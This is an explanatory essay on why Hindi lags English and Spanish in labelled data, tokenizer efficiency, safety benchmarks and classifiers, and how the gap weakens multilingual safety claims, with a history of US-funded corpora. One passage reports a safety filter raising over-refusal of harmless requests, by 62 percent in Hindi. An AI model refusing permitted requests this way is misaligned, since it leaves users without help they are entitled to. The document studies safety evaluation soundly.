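# Why Hindi has less annotated data and safety tooling than English and Spanish, and what that means for safety claims

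## What language technology needs from a language

Language technology is software that takes in or produces human language, such as machine translation, speech recognition, search and, most prominently now, chatbots that run on large language models. Engineers build it from examples. Some are plain text, from which the software learns vocabulary and grammar. Others are annotated data, which is text or speech that people have labeled with information such as the part of speech of each word, the correct answer to a question, or whether a comment is hateful. English has more annotated data than any other language. Hindi, which some 600 million people speak as a first or second language, has much less, and in many respects less than Spanish.

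The shortage affects safety because developers use labelled examples to train models to decline harmful requests and to test whether they do. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), a safety test in twelve South Asian languages, classes all twelve, including Hindi, as low-resource compared with English. Such a language has little usable data for building language technology, however many people speak it. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri attribute the mismatch between speakers and data partly to patchy coverage on the web and Wikipedia, varying spelling and scattered digital collections.

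### Hindi on paper and on the phone

Hindi is an Indo-Aryan language and the common language of much of northern India. It is written in Devanagari, a script in which a consonant letter includes a vowel unless another sign changes it. Article 343 of the Constitution (reproduced in the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Article 120*) makes Hindi in Devanagari the official language of the Union, and it kept English in official use for fifteen years from 1950. *The Official Languages Act, 1963* allowed English to continue beside Hindi in Union business after that period, and since 1968 it has required both languages for the central government's rules, press communiqués, contracts, licences and tender forms. Most educated Hindi speakers are fluent in English, according to the university lecture slides *Lang in 10*.

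Typed conversation looks quite different from the official language. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?", which asks how to get a loan. "Loan" is English, but the other words are Hindi, as is the word order, with the verb at the end. In Devanagari the sentence is ये लोन के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा, which shares no letters with the Latin version, so software that has learned one spelling has no direct way to match the other. Hindi written in Latin letters is called romanised Hindi. Using two languages in one sentence or conversation is called code-mixing, and the mixture of Hindi and English is called Hinglish.

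Das and colleagues attribute the habit of typing mixed Hindi and English in Latin letters to character limits, typing by sound on smartphones, and convenience. According to *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), this is how hundreds of millions of bilingual speakers ordinarily type, including to chatbots. The mixture has no standard spelling ("yeh" is also "ye"), and *Safety Alignment Illusion* (2026) lists this as a difficulty along with the scarcity of mixed text for training. Although people mostly write the casual mixture in Latin letters, models do not reliably do so, and many of the model outputs in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) contained Devanagari.

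### One request through a deployed system

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, in Hindi, to write a short message claiming that the polio vaccine makes children infertile, so that they can forward it to their neighbours. The chatbot's answer depends on work its developer did long before the request.

The model can read the request because, in the first stage of its training, it learned to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of raw text, which nobody has to label. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two models from the AI company Anthropic, lists the training data as publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The Hindi pages in such a mixture teach a model Hindi, and quite possibly the vaccine rumour too. A model that has completed only this stage has learned to continue text, and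 the requested message is a good continuation of the request.

Safety training comes after a model's initial learning from text and teaches it to decline harmful requests and behave as intended. A developer might show the model harmful requests with suitable answers, or pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Much of this annotated data takes human work. Anthropic, for example, engages workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad output.

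*Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, describes how one such dataset was made. Paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Spanish and English, wrote harmful prompts in their own language. They translated each prompt into English, named the category of harm, and marked the harm as "global" if people anywhere would recognise it or "local" if it depended on a particular culture or history. The vaccine rumour would probably count as global, and a caste-based insult as local. Data originally written by native speakers, like this, is unusual. The primer describes the datasets for this stage of training as almost entirely English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English, and in October 2026 *How I Aligned Your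 Model* still described safety training as heavily focused on English.

Many developers add a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into harmful and harmless, rather than relying on the chatbot alone. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes one, Llama Guard 3, in unusual detail. It can block the vaccine request before it reaches the chatbot, or block the finished message before it reaches the user. Meta trained it on prompts and responses labelled with thirteen categories of hazard, starting with English data and adding other languages. The people who choose a classifier's labels decide what it treats as harmful, and none of these thirteen categories is specifically health misinformation. Llama Guard 3 would therefore miss the rumour unless it fell under "Specialized Advice".

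With the filter at both points, Meta's largest Llama 3 model gave 71 percent fewer policy-violating answers in Hindi and 60 percent fewer in Spanish. Over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request as if it were harmful, rose by 62 percent in Hindi and 27 percent in Spanish. Each figure is a change from the unfiltered model's own rate in that language, so the figures show that the filter's trade-off differed between the two languages, but not which language ended up safer.

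Labelled examples for a classifier can also come from translation. *PolyGuard* (2025) assembled 1.91 million samples in seventeen languages, including Hindi, with labels for harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Some samples came from real conversations between people and chatbots, and some from machine translations of an English dataset, which people then checked. Many smaller teams have no such data. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) reports that they take a model "off the shelf" with English safety filters, although their users write in mixtures such as Hindi and English. Models find such text hard even when the task comes with clear instructions. Das and colleagues tested nineteen models on mixed, romanised versions of seven tasks in four Indian languages, and detecting toxic language was one of the two tasks with the lowest accuracy.

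Before release, the developer will want to know how often requests like the one about the vaccine succeed. To measure this, it needs a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which also allows systems to be compared. For example, *IndicSafe* has 500 prompts per language, including 45 on health misinformation, such as vaccine conspiracies, and 125 harmless questions that a model should answer. Researchers with regional expertise wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers translated them into Hindi and eleven other languages. *IndicSafe* is therefore a translated benchmark, though its subject matter is South Asian. Peppin and colleagues point out that translating a safety test can remove a prompt's harmful intent. A model that gives a harmless answer then passes, even though it was not tested on the harmful request.

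Anthropic's test of harmful requests covers sixteen policy areas in seven languages. It includes Hindi but not Spanish, although Spanish usually has more data and safety tooling. However, the company publishes only one combined score for the seven languages, so readers cannot work out the score for Hindi.

A language's safety tooling consists of the datasets of harmful and harmless text, classifiers and tests that people use to detect, prevent or measure harmful output. A test also needs a grader, the person or model that decides whether each response was safe. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each of 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then graded a sample of 3,000, balanced across the languages, or about 250 responses in each.

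They report the match between model and people as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The study's average was 0.64. If the model and the annotators both used the four labels in the proportions of the full results, where about half the responses were safe, they would agree on 34 percent of items by chance, and a kappa of 0.64 would mean they agreed on about 76 percent. That is respectable for a task with many borderline cases, but the grader and a bilingual person would still disagree on roughly one response in four, which is a lot when measuring a difference of a few points between languages.

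Graders can also err in the more familiar language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a model grader that passed an English estimate of someone's credit score as safe but marked the Hindi translation unsafe. The estimate came without explanation or disclaimer, and the human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. One case cannot establish a pattern, but only the language differed between the two versions. Safety scores also depend partly on how strict the grader is. Anthropic grades conservatively, and counted as failures some responses that discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail.

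### How a model can speak a language it has hardly any safety examples in

A chatbot could write faultless Hindi, and even refuse the vaccine request in Hindi, with almost no safety examples in that language. Its fluency comes from raw text, which needs no labels. When it does refuse, the refusal may come from cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies something it learned in one language to another language where it was never taught it.

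Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when a model was asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. The model then put the resulting idea of largeness into the language of the question. In a comparison of two models, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in the larger one.

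Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models of their own so that they could control the mixture of languages. In the most lopsided mixture English made up 90 percent of the text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese had 2.5 percent each. The model nonetheless learned to predict text competitively in the minority languages. The researchers then measured, for each internal feature f, the share p of its activity that fell in each language l, and computed the entropy

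H(f) = −Σ pₗ(f) log pₗ(f)

which is highest for a feature that is equally active in all five. Scores were low in the model's early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. Text enters in a particular language, in other words, passes through a region that the languages share, and leaves in a particular language again. The pattern appeared even in a model that had seen no English.

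If the shared region represents a notion such as "request for medical misinformation", English examples that tie it to a refusal ought to affect Hindi as well. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) offers evidence for such shared pathways, while Meta's engineers found that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer". Both can be true, because the shared region helps only with content that reaches it. Harrasse and colleagues trace part of the weaker performance in Arabic to software that splits Arabic words into fragments, which the early layers must piece together. Neither tracing experiment included Hindi, but romanised Hindi, whose spelling varies, could plausibly cause a similar problem. An insult based on caste may also have no counterpart among the English examples, leaving little to transfer.

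### The question

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a gap in capability and safety between a few globally dominant languages and many others. Hindi is hard to place in this divide because it has hundreds of millions of speakers and the backing of a large state, yet it has less labelled material than Spanish in many of the places where a developer would look. The reasons have as much to do with institutions, money and habits of writing as with software.

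A model trained on few Hindi examples may still be safe in Hindi, because refusals may carry over from English. But the shortage can weaken claims that the model is safe. Showing that refusals carry over requires a sound Hindi benchmark and a reliable Hindi grader, and both depend on the same scarce labelled data and annotators.

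## How large the gap is, and what is being counted

Hindi has far fewer resources than English but far more than almost every other language, so whether it counts as low-resource depends on the comparison. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri) calls Hindi low-resource because the comparison is with English. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares nearly 2,500 languages with one another and puts Hindi in one of the top two of six classes, which together hold only 25 languages.

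### Datasets as units

Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which has about 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which has 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali 5,500. The catalogues of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) and the European Language Resources Association (ELRA), which distribute datasets, listed 69 items with Dutch data and 2 with Somali. Per speaker, Dutch had some 226 times as many Wikipedia articles as Somali but only 21 times as many catalogue items, so the size of the gap can differ about tenfold depending on what is counted.

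The study counts each item in the LDC or ELRA catalogue as one labelled resource and each Wikipedia page as one unlabelled resource. A labelled dataset counts once, however large it is, on the assumption that each one represents a certain amount of effort. Joshi and colleagues had good reason not to add up individual examples, since a translation system needs millions of sentence pairs, a question-answering system can manage with about 100,000 questions, and speech data is measured in hours.

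*Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two Hindi–English chatbots. The training data for the larger one included 2.6 million examples of transliteration (rewriting words from one script in another) and 22,000 Hindi instructions. Counting examples would give transliteration far more weight than the instructions, although the instructions are what teach a chatbot to answer requests.

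Counting datasets ignores their size, so a test of a thousand sentences counts as much as a corpus of a million. Relying on the two catalogues also leaves out any Hindi dataset that a university releases only on its own website. Joshi and colleagues accepted these limitations because the catalogues offered consistent quality.

They then sorted languages by both kinds of resource:

- Class 0 has 2,191 languages, with virtually no data of either kind.
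- Class 1 languages, such as Bhojpuri, have some raw text but almost no labelled data.
- Class 2 languages, such as Zulu, have a small set of labelled data.
- Class 3 languages, such as Indonesian and Bengali, have a strong presence on the web but too little labelled data.
- Class 4 has 18 languages, including Russian, Korean and Dutch. Their raw text is comparable to that of the top class, but they have less labelled data.
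- Class 5 has seven languages, including English and Spanish, in which companies and governments have invested heavily.

Joshi and colleagues list Hindi among languages in classes 4 and 5 without saying which class it belongs to. Class 4 fits better, because Hindi is shorter on labelled data than on raw text. The two classes are far apart. When the researchers ranked languages by how often papers at ACL, a leading conference in the field, mentioned them, class 5 languages had an average rank of about 3 and class 4 languages about 20.

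### Three kinds of scarcity

A single ranking still hides what a language lacks. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, separate three conditions that researchers often run together under "low-resource":

- Data scarcity means too little text for a model's initial training or for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a task.
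- Evaluation scarcity means that nobody has designed benchmarks for the language.
- Institutional scarcity means too few research facilities, too little capacity for annotation, and too little say for the language's speakers in how people build benchmarks.

A language can have one of these kinds of scarcity without the others. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, and researchers commonly class it as low-resource because it has limited digital data. Yet Mustafa and Wu list it, along with Arabic and Indonesian, among the languages with the most safety and ethics tests written by native speakers. Hindi's resources also vary by kind of scarcity, and even its data has to be assessed separately for raw and labelled text, because the two are not equally scarce.

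### English, Spanish and Hindi side by side

Comparable counts for all three languages are rare. For raw text, the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet's *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025) gives each language's estimated share of the world's speakers and of web content, with a margin of error of plus or minus 20 percent.

Universal Dependencies, an open project that applies a single scheme of grammatical labels to more than 150 languages, is one of the most uniform sources of labelled text. Its datasets, called treebanks, are collections of sentences in which each word is labelled with its part of speech and grammatical role. The main Hindi treebank is *UD Hindi HDTB*. *UD Spanish AnCora* is a natural counterpart because both consist of news text that people labelled by hand.

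The remaining figures come from *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022). They count the training examples available in English and Hindi for four standard tasks: labelling parts of speech, finding names, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper covers the languages of India, so these rows have no Spanish figure.

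The last column of the table shows each count divided by the language's share of speakers, scaled so that Hindi is 1. A value of 2.2 means the language has 2.2 times as much per speaker as Hindi.

| Measure | English | Spanish | Hindi | Per speaker (Hindi = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's first- and second-language speakers | 14.13% | 5.22% | 5.68% | – |
| Estimated share of web content | 20.08% | 7.70% | 3.77% | English 2.1, Spanish 2.2 |
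| Words and punctuation marks in one news treebank | – | 547,558 | 351,704 | Spanish 1.7 |
| Training sentences with part-of-speech labels | 21,261 | – | 13,305 | English 0.6 |
| Training examples for finding names | 20,000 | – | 5,000 | English 1.6 |
| Training examples for question answering | 88,602 | – | 0 original, 88,602 translated | Hindi has no originals |
| Training examples for judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | – | 0 original, 392,702 translated | Hindi has no originals |

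Hindi trails Spanish by a factor of about two on most of these measures, a much smaller gap than the one between Dutch and Somali. The comparison with English depends heavily on the task. English has more sentences with part-of-speech labels, but it also has about two and a half times as many speakers, so Hindi has more of these sentences per speaker. The raw count matters more for building a system, because the number of sentences needed to train a part-of-speech tagger does not grow with the population. The per-speaker figure is better for judging whether investment is proportional to the number of speakers.

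For the two tasks at the bottom of the table, Hindi has exactly as much data as English if translated examples count, but none if only examples originally written in Hindi do. Khanuja and colleagues defend using the translations to train systems for these tasks, citing evidence that the translated data works about as well as human-produced training sets. That defence does not extend to testing whether a system copes with what Hindi speakers actually write.

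The languages' treebanks differ more in variety than in size. The Spanish and Hindi treebanks in the table have almost the same number of sentences, 17,662 and 16,649. The Spanish one is larger in the table because its sentences average 31 words and punctuation marks, against 21 in Hindi. English has at least nine treebanks in Universal Dependencies, including conversations between children and adults and spoken requests for flight information. Spanish has *UD Spanish COSER*, which covers rural speech. The second Hindi treebank, *UD Hindi PUD*, is a test set of 1,000 translated sentences. Three quarters were originally in English, and the rest were translated from German, French, Italian or Spanish into Hindi through English.

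The web figures also need caution because nobody can count the whole web. The Observatory estimates content indirectly, partly from the number of speakers who are online, on the theory that more connected speakers lead to more pages. Some of Hindi's low share therefore comes from the method. The ratio of a language's share of web content to its share of internet users is 0.88 for Hindi and 1.16 for Spanish. With a margin of 20 percent on each figure, the two ranges overlap, but the per-speaker gap is too wide for that margin to explain.

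Counts of collected pages have a different bias. Common Crawl, which distributes free copies of web pages in bulk, acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. A language's share of that collection depends on which pages the crawler collected as well as what people published. This share may be the more relevant number for a developer who trains on such a collection, because a model cannot learn from Hindi pages that the crawler missed.

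### Who counts as a Hindi speaker

Every per-speaker figure depends on who is counted as a speaker. The usual worldwide total for Hindi is about 600 million. Khanuja and colleagues use 691.6 million for India alone because they include people who speak Hindi as a third language. Using their figure instead of the usual total lowers Hindi's data per speaker by 13 percent.

The Indian census groups many forms of speech under "Hindi". Khanuja and colleagues, citing the 2011 census, put the number at 58 dialects. One of these is Bhojpuri, which linguists often treat as a separate language. Joshi and colleagues also list it separately, in class 1, and Universal Dependencies gives it its own treebank. If a comparison takes the number of Hindi speakers from the census and the number of Hindi datasets from these sources, it counts Bhojpuri speakers but leaves out Bhojpuri data.

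The effect could be large. Suppose that a third of the people in the census total mainly speak Bhojpuri or another language in the group. Excluding them would raise Hindi's data per speaker by half, even though the amount of data would stay the same. The people excluded would gain nothing, and their own languages would rank near the bottom instead of near the top. A safety test in standard Hindi also covers the everyday speech of fewer people than the census total implies, although many of the others also use standard Hindi.

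Mixed Hindi and English raises the same difficulty. Universal Dependencies gives it a separate language code and its own treebank, *UD Hindi English HIENCS*, which draws on social media, so a count of "Hindi" treebanks misses the kind of Hindi that people type to a chatbot. Including this treebank would overstate how much data is ready to use, because the download contains the grammatical labels but not the text, which users must obtain elsewhere and merge with a script.

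### What a Hindi sentence costs in tokens

Developers usually measure text collections in tokens, which distorts comparisons between scripts. A token is a piece of text from the fixed vocabulary of a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into these pieces. It may be a whole word, part of a word or even a fraction of one letter.

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from bytes, the units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If the sample is mostly English, most of the new units will be pieces of English words.

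Devanagari starts at a disadvantage. In UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, an accented letter such as é takes two, and each Devanagari sign takes three. The question about the loan from the previous section makes a convenient example:

| Version | Sentence | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi in Devanagari | ये लोन के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा | 35 | 91 |
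| Romanised Hindi | Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega | 39 | 39 |
| Spanish | Qué tendré que hacer para este préstamo | 39 | 42 |

The character count treats vowel signs, and the dot under ड़, as separate characters. Even so, the Devanagari version has the fewest characters, but it has by far the most bytes. A byte-level tokenizer with no merges would need 91 tokens for it and 42 for the Spanish. Merging tends to widen the gap when the tokenizer's training sample is mostly English, because Spanish can reuse letter sequences learned from English and Devanagari shares none of them.

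Singh and colleagues measured the result in real tokenizers as "fertility", the average number of tokens per word. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 tokenizer used 2.61 tokens per Hindi word and 1.35 per English word. They extended its vocabulary by 20 percent with the most frequent Hindi pieces from their own training text, which lowered the Hindi figure to 1.19 and left the English figure unchanged. At those averages, the eight Hindi words in the example would take about 21 tokens before the extension and about 10 after it.

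The penalty thus came from how engineers had filled the vocabulary, and it took little to repair. Extending the vocabulary by only 10 percent brought the figure down to 1.27, while going from 20 to 30 percent gained almost nothing. Without such a repair, the extra tokens require more computation and slow down answers, and less text fits into the model's context window. A window of 8,192 tokens, the length that Singh and colleagues used in training, holds about 6,100 English words but only 3,100 Hindi words with the original tokenizer. With the extended tokenizer, it holds about 6,900 Hindi words.

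The number of tokens per word also affects how large a Hindi corpus appears. Singh and colleagues trained on 65 billion tokens of Hindi, which would be about 55 billion words at 1.19 tokens per word but 25 billion at 2.61. A developer with a less efficient tokenizer can therefore report more Hindi data from the same text. These tokens also differ from the tokens in a treebank, which are words and punctuation marks.

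### Where the tests are missing

The scarcity of evaluations is harder to express as a ratio, but Khanuja and colleagues came close to measuring it when they studied how fairly language technology serves English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. An average score would not show this, because it can rise when only the best-served languages improve, so they calculated two further numbers.

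One weights each language by its speakers:

M = Σ dₗ uₗ

Here dₗ is language l's share of the speakers counted, and uₗ is the system's performance in that language as a fraction of the best possible performance, usually that of humans. Hindi accounts for 44 percent of the speakers counted. A system that matched human performance in Hindi and failed completely in the other 22 languages would score 0.44.

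The other number is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the scores of two languages, n is the number of languages and x̄ is the average score. G is 0 when all languages score the same and approaches 1 when a system works in only one of many languages. Even the best models had an average G of about 0.76 across the four tasks. For comparison, Khanuja and colleagues cite estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income distribution.

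Khanuja and colleagues conclude that no model had yet dealt with the disparity between languages, but most of that disparity comes from missing tests. The task of judging whether one sentence follows from another had test data in only three of the 23 languages (English, Hindi and Urdu). If a model scored equally well in those three and the other twenty counted as zero, the coefficient would be 1 − 3/23, or 0.87. The reported values were 0.87 and 0.88. Question answering had tests in four languages, which gives 0.83, the same as the reported value. Without new test sets, even a better model could hardly have changed these numbers. Khanuja and colleagues recommend building test sets for all the languages as the first step.

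Hindi had test data for all four tasks, so by this standard it is one of India's privileged languages. It is also a useful source of training data for the others. Fine-tuning Google's MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, on Hindi examples instead of English ones raised its speaker-weighted score from 58.0 to 61.3 out of 100.

On the task of finding names, 1,000 training examples gave a score of 60.4 when they were all in English, 71.3 when they were all in Hindi, and 74.1 when they were split equally among seven languages. Ten thousand English examples gave only 70.5. A modest amount of labelling in the right languages can therefore beat ten times as much in English, at least for a fairly simple task. The higher score for the seven-language mix also weakens the case for spending an Indian annotation budget on Hindi alone.

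Hindi is further behind in safety than in these general tasks. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 multilingual or otherwise relevant benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, of which 27 test safety and 10 test general ability. Nine of the 10 general benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks do. BharatBench, one of the general benchmarks, was built with in-house linguists for 22 Indian languages, and Mustafa and Wu found no safety benchmark for Indian languages on that scale.

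Their collection also includes nine single-language works. Two cover English and others cover Arabic, Bengali, Chinese and Polish, but none covers Hindi or Spanish. The absence of Spanish suggests that class 5 status does not guarantee a language a dedicated safety test. Hindi does appear in multilingual safety tests such as *IndicSafe*, but few tests are designed specifically for it.

### Whether Hindi lacks researchers

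The evidence for institutional scarcity in Hindi is weaker than the evidence for the other conditions. To look for research communities, Joshi and colleagues trained a model on the titles and abstracts of conference papers. The model placed authors and languages closer together the more similar their papers were. For each language, they took the ten nearest authors and checked how high that language ranked among the languages nearest to each author. A score of 1 would mean that the language ranked first for all ten.

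Hindi scored above 0.75, compared with averages of 0.48 in class 4 and 0.69 in class 0, where the few authors who work on a language tend to specialise in it. Javanese scored 0.23 and Burmese 0.02, although both have millions of speakers. Hindi thus had a body of researchers devoted to it by 2020. Khanuja and colleagues list several groups working on Indian languages, including the non-profit community AI4Bharat and Google's and Microsoft's research labs in India.

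But specialists are only one part of what Mustafa and Wu mean by institutional capacity. The score measures what researchers write about, so it would be the same whether a group could pay five hundred annotators or none.

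## How English and Spanish accumulated labelled data

The US government, mainly through its defence research agency, DARPA, paid for much of the labelled English data that researchers shared. Its early support for language technology was unsteady. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that a critical report in 1966 all but ended American work on machine translation for more than a decade. DARPA returned to the field around 1986 with a speech recognition programme. All teams in the programme used the same data, and a neutral party regularly tested their systems with a measure fixed in advance. Each team then had to explain its methods to the others.

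Researchers call this the common task method. *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science* (Liberman, 2016) describes it as an open competition that groups without a DARPA contract could enter. In a 2002 speech, *Human Language Technology*, the DARPA manager Charles Wayne said that the agency could not pay outside groups to take part but did pay to run the evaluations. A language with a labelled dataset and a funded test could therefore attract much more research than its sponsor paid for.

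Labelled data was expensive, though, and the groups that had it often kept it to themselves. In the early 1990s Wayne invited bids to run a shared archive, and Mark Liberman wrote the University of Pennsylvania's winning bid, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *LDC Overview*. The consortium, which runs the archive, opened in 1992 with a DARPA grant, on condition that it later support itself. Members pay an annual fee and keep access to every corpus (a collection of text or speech) released that year. By 2022 the consortium had more than 900 corpora in 107 languages and varieties.

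This history affects the counts in the previous section because Joshi and colleagues used the LDC's catalogue as one of their two measures of labelled data. Cieri and colleagues link the LDC's corpora to 91 research programmes, including many large ones run by US defence and intelligence agencies. The number of catalogue items in a language therefore partly reflects how much those agencies wanted to process that language.

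### The Penn Treebank

Until about 1990, programmers built language-processing systems entirely by hand, writing the grammar rules themselves, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines* (1994). With enough labelled text, a program could instead infer patterns in the language from examples. The Penn Treebank, which the University of Pennsylvania began in 1989, provided that text for English. DARPA and the research offices of the US Air Force and Army funded it, with seed money from General Electric.

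*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, 1993) reports that by November 1992 annotators had marked the part of speech of 4.9 million words and punctuation marks, and the sentence structure of 2.9 million. Nearly two thirds of the material was Dow Jones newswire. The rest included government bulletins on canning vegetables and the Brown Corpus, an older labelled collection of American English.

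A program assigned the labels first, and a person corrected them. One sentence in the corpus begins "Battle-tested industrial managers here always buck up nervous newcomers". The program labelled "buck" as the base form of a verb and "up" as a preposition. The annotator changed "buck" to a present-tense verb and "up" to a particle, a word that belongs with the verb.

Before adopting this method, the project compared it with labelling from scratch. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics took an average of 44 minutes to label 1,000 words by hand, but only 20 minutes to correct the program's labels. They also disagreed with one another less often when correcting, on 4.1 percent of words instead of 7.2 percent. The program, from AT&T Bell Labs, had been trained on the Brown Corpus, an older collection of labelled English. Existing labelled text therefore made it faster to label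 more, an advantage that languages without such a corpus lack.

The labour was modest for such an influential resource. Trained annotators corrected more than 3,000 words an hour for parts of speech and about 750 for sentence structure. At those speeds, one pass through the corpus would take roughly 5,500 hours, or less than three years for one full-time worker. The total work was greater, because annotators needed weeks of practice and researchers had to design the labels, write the guidelines and build the editing tools, but a government could still give a language a treebank without a large team of annotators.

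The most heavily used part of *Treebank-3* (Marcus, Santorini and colleagues, 1999) has about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, in 2,499 stories chosen from 98,732. In 1995, *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing* presented a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, trained on sections 2 to 21 of the *Journal* text, or about 40,000 sentences. Those sections became the standard training set, and section 23 became the standard test set.

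A decade later, researchers were still competing to parse the same articles most accurately. The ACL's *Parsing (State of the art)* lists a score of 91.4 percent for a parser from 2005 and 92.1 percent for an improved version from 2006. A gain that small can be measured only if both parsers analyse the same sentences and the same program scores them. Because the test was fixed, parsers also scored higher if they were good at one kind of English, the business journalism of 1989.

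The corpus remained in use after the methods it was built for had been replaced. *Pushing the Limits of ChatGPT on NLP Tasks* (2023) used it to test a chatbot on parts of speech and sentence structure. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *LDC May 2022 Newsletter* (2022) lists Treebank-3 among its ten most distributed corpora and describes the *Wall Street Journal* section as a model for treebanks in many languages.

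The shared data was not free. An undated copy of the catalogue entry at the University of Hamburg lists a price of $2,500 for non-members. Companies also had to be members of the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) to obtain a commercial licence for almost any LDC database, according to the consortium's *Early renewing members save* (2015).

### Spanish in American evaluations

Spanish entered this system early. One of the smaller parts of the Penn Treebank consists of English news stories about terrorism in South America, some translated from Spanish. In 1994 Spanish became the first language other than English in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search-system tests run by the US standards agency NIST.

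A search test needs a collection of documents, a list of topics to search for, and people's judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. The data for the first Spanish test arrived late, and only four groups took part. Ten took part in 1995, according to NIST's *Overview* of that year's track. Each system searched about 200 megabytes of *El Norte*, a newspaper from Monterrey in Mexico, and returned its best 1,000 documents for each of 25 topics. NIST's *Overview* of the 1996 track reports that seven groups took part and searched a new set of documents from Agence France Presse's Spanish newswire.

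According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's (LDC) *Documentation for TREC Spanish*, researchers can download the topics and relevance judgements from NIST but must get the articles from the LDC under a special agreement. Many of NIST's collections in other languages are less widely available and less well supported than the English ones, according to its *Data* page for documents in those languages.

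The US Department of Defense ran a different test in 1996, covering Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Systems had to find the names of people, organisations and places in news articles, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money. *The Multilingual Entity Task (MET) Overview* (Merchant, Okurowski and Chinchor, 1996) reports that government language teams labelled 100 training articles by hand. The LDC supplied the text. *Approaches in MET (Multi-Lingual Entity Task)* (Ayuso, Bikel and colleagues, 1996) describes how the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and the contractor BBN jointly entered the Spanish task.

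The organisers scored each system with the F-measure, which combines two quantities:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of the correct answers that it finds. A system that marks every word as a name has perfect recall but poor precision, so it gets a low score. The best Spanish system scored 93.0 and the worst 83.4. Two human analysts scored 91.4 and 88.6 when compared with the final answer key on articles from an earlier trial run.

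Labelling an article took the analysts eight minutes on average, so 100 articles meant about thirteen hours of work. The work required so little effort partly because the organisers adapted their guidelines and scoring software from an English test. Some competitors had also worked on Spanish before. Once a task was well specified in English, extending it to another language could take only days of labelling, provided that a sponsor wanted that language and had people who could read it.

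### The languages DARPA chose

By 2002 DARPA had other priorities. Its TIDES programme, which aimed to help English speakers find and understand foreign-language information, and its EARS programme, on transcribing speech, both focused on English, Chinese and Arabic. Wayne described the three languages as "clearly important and distinctly different from one another", and said that DARPA had accelerated its work on Arabic after the attacks of 11 September 2001. DARPA also planned to cover Arabic, Chinese, Dari, Farsi and Pashto in a third programme, for spoken translation in the field.

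Strassel, Maxwell and Cieri (2003) write in *Linguistic Resource Creation for Research and Technology Development* that TIDES chose its first languages partly because they already had enough data for research to proceed without much delay. This made languages with data more likely to receive funding for more data.

Wayne expected that researchers would later adapt the technology to other languages "rapidly and inexpensively", because the new methods learned from examples rather than relying on the grammar of any one language. But most languages lacked examples, and a year later Strassel and colleagues identified the lack of training data as the main obstacle for all but a handful of the most common languages. In June 2003, TIDES made Hindi the subject of a one-month exercise in building resources quickly. US intelligence research later addressed the shortage more directly through two multi-year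 programmes, Babel and MATERIAL, which Rubino describes in *IARPA's Contribution to Human Language Technology Development for Low Resource Languages*.

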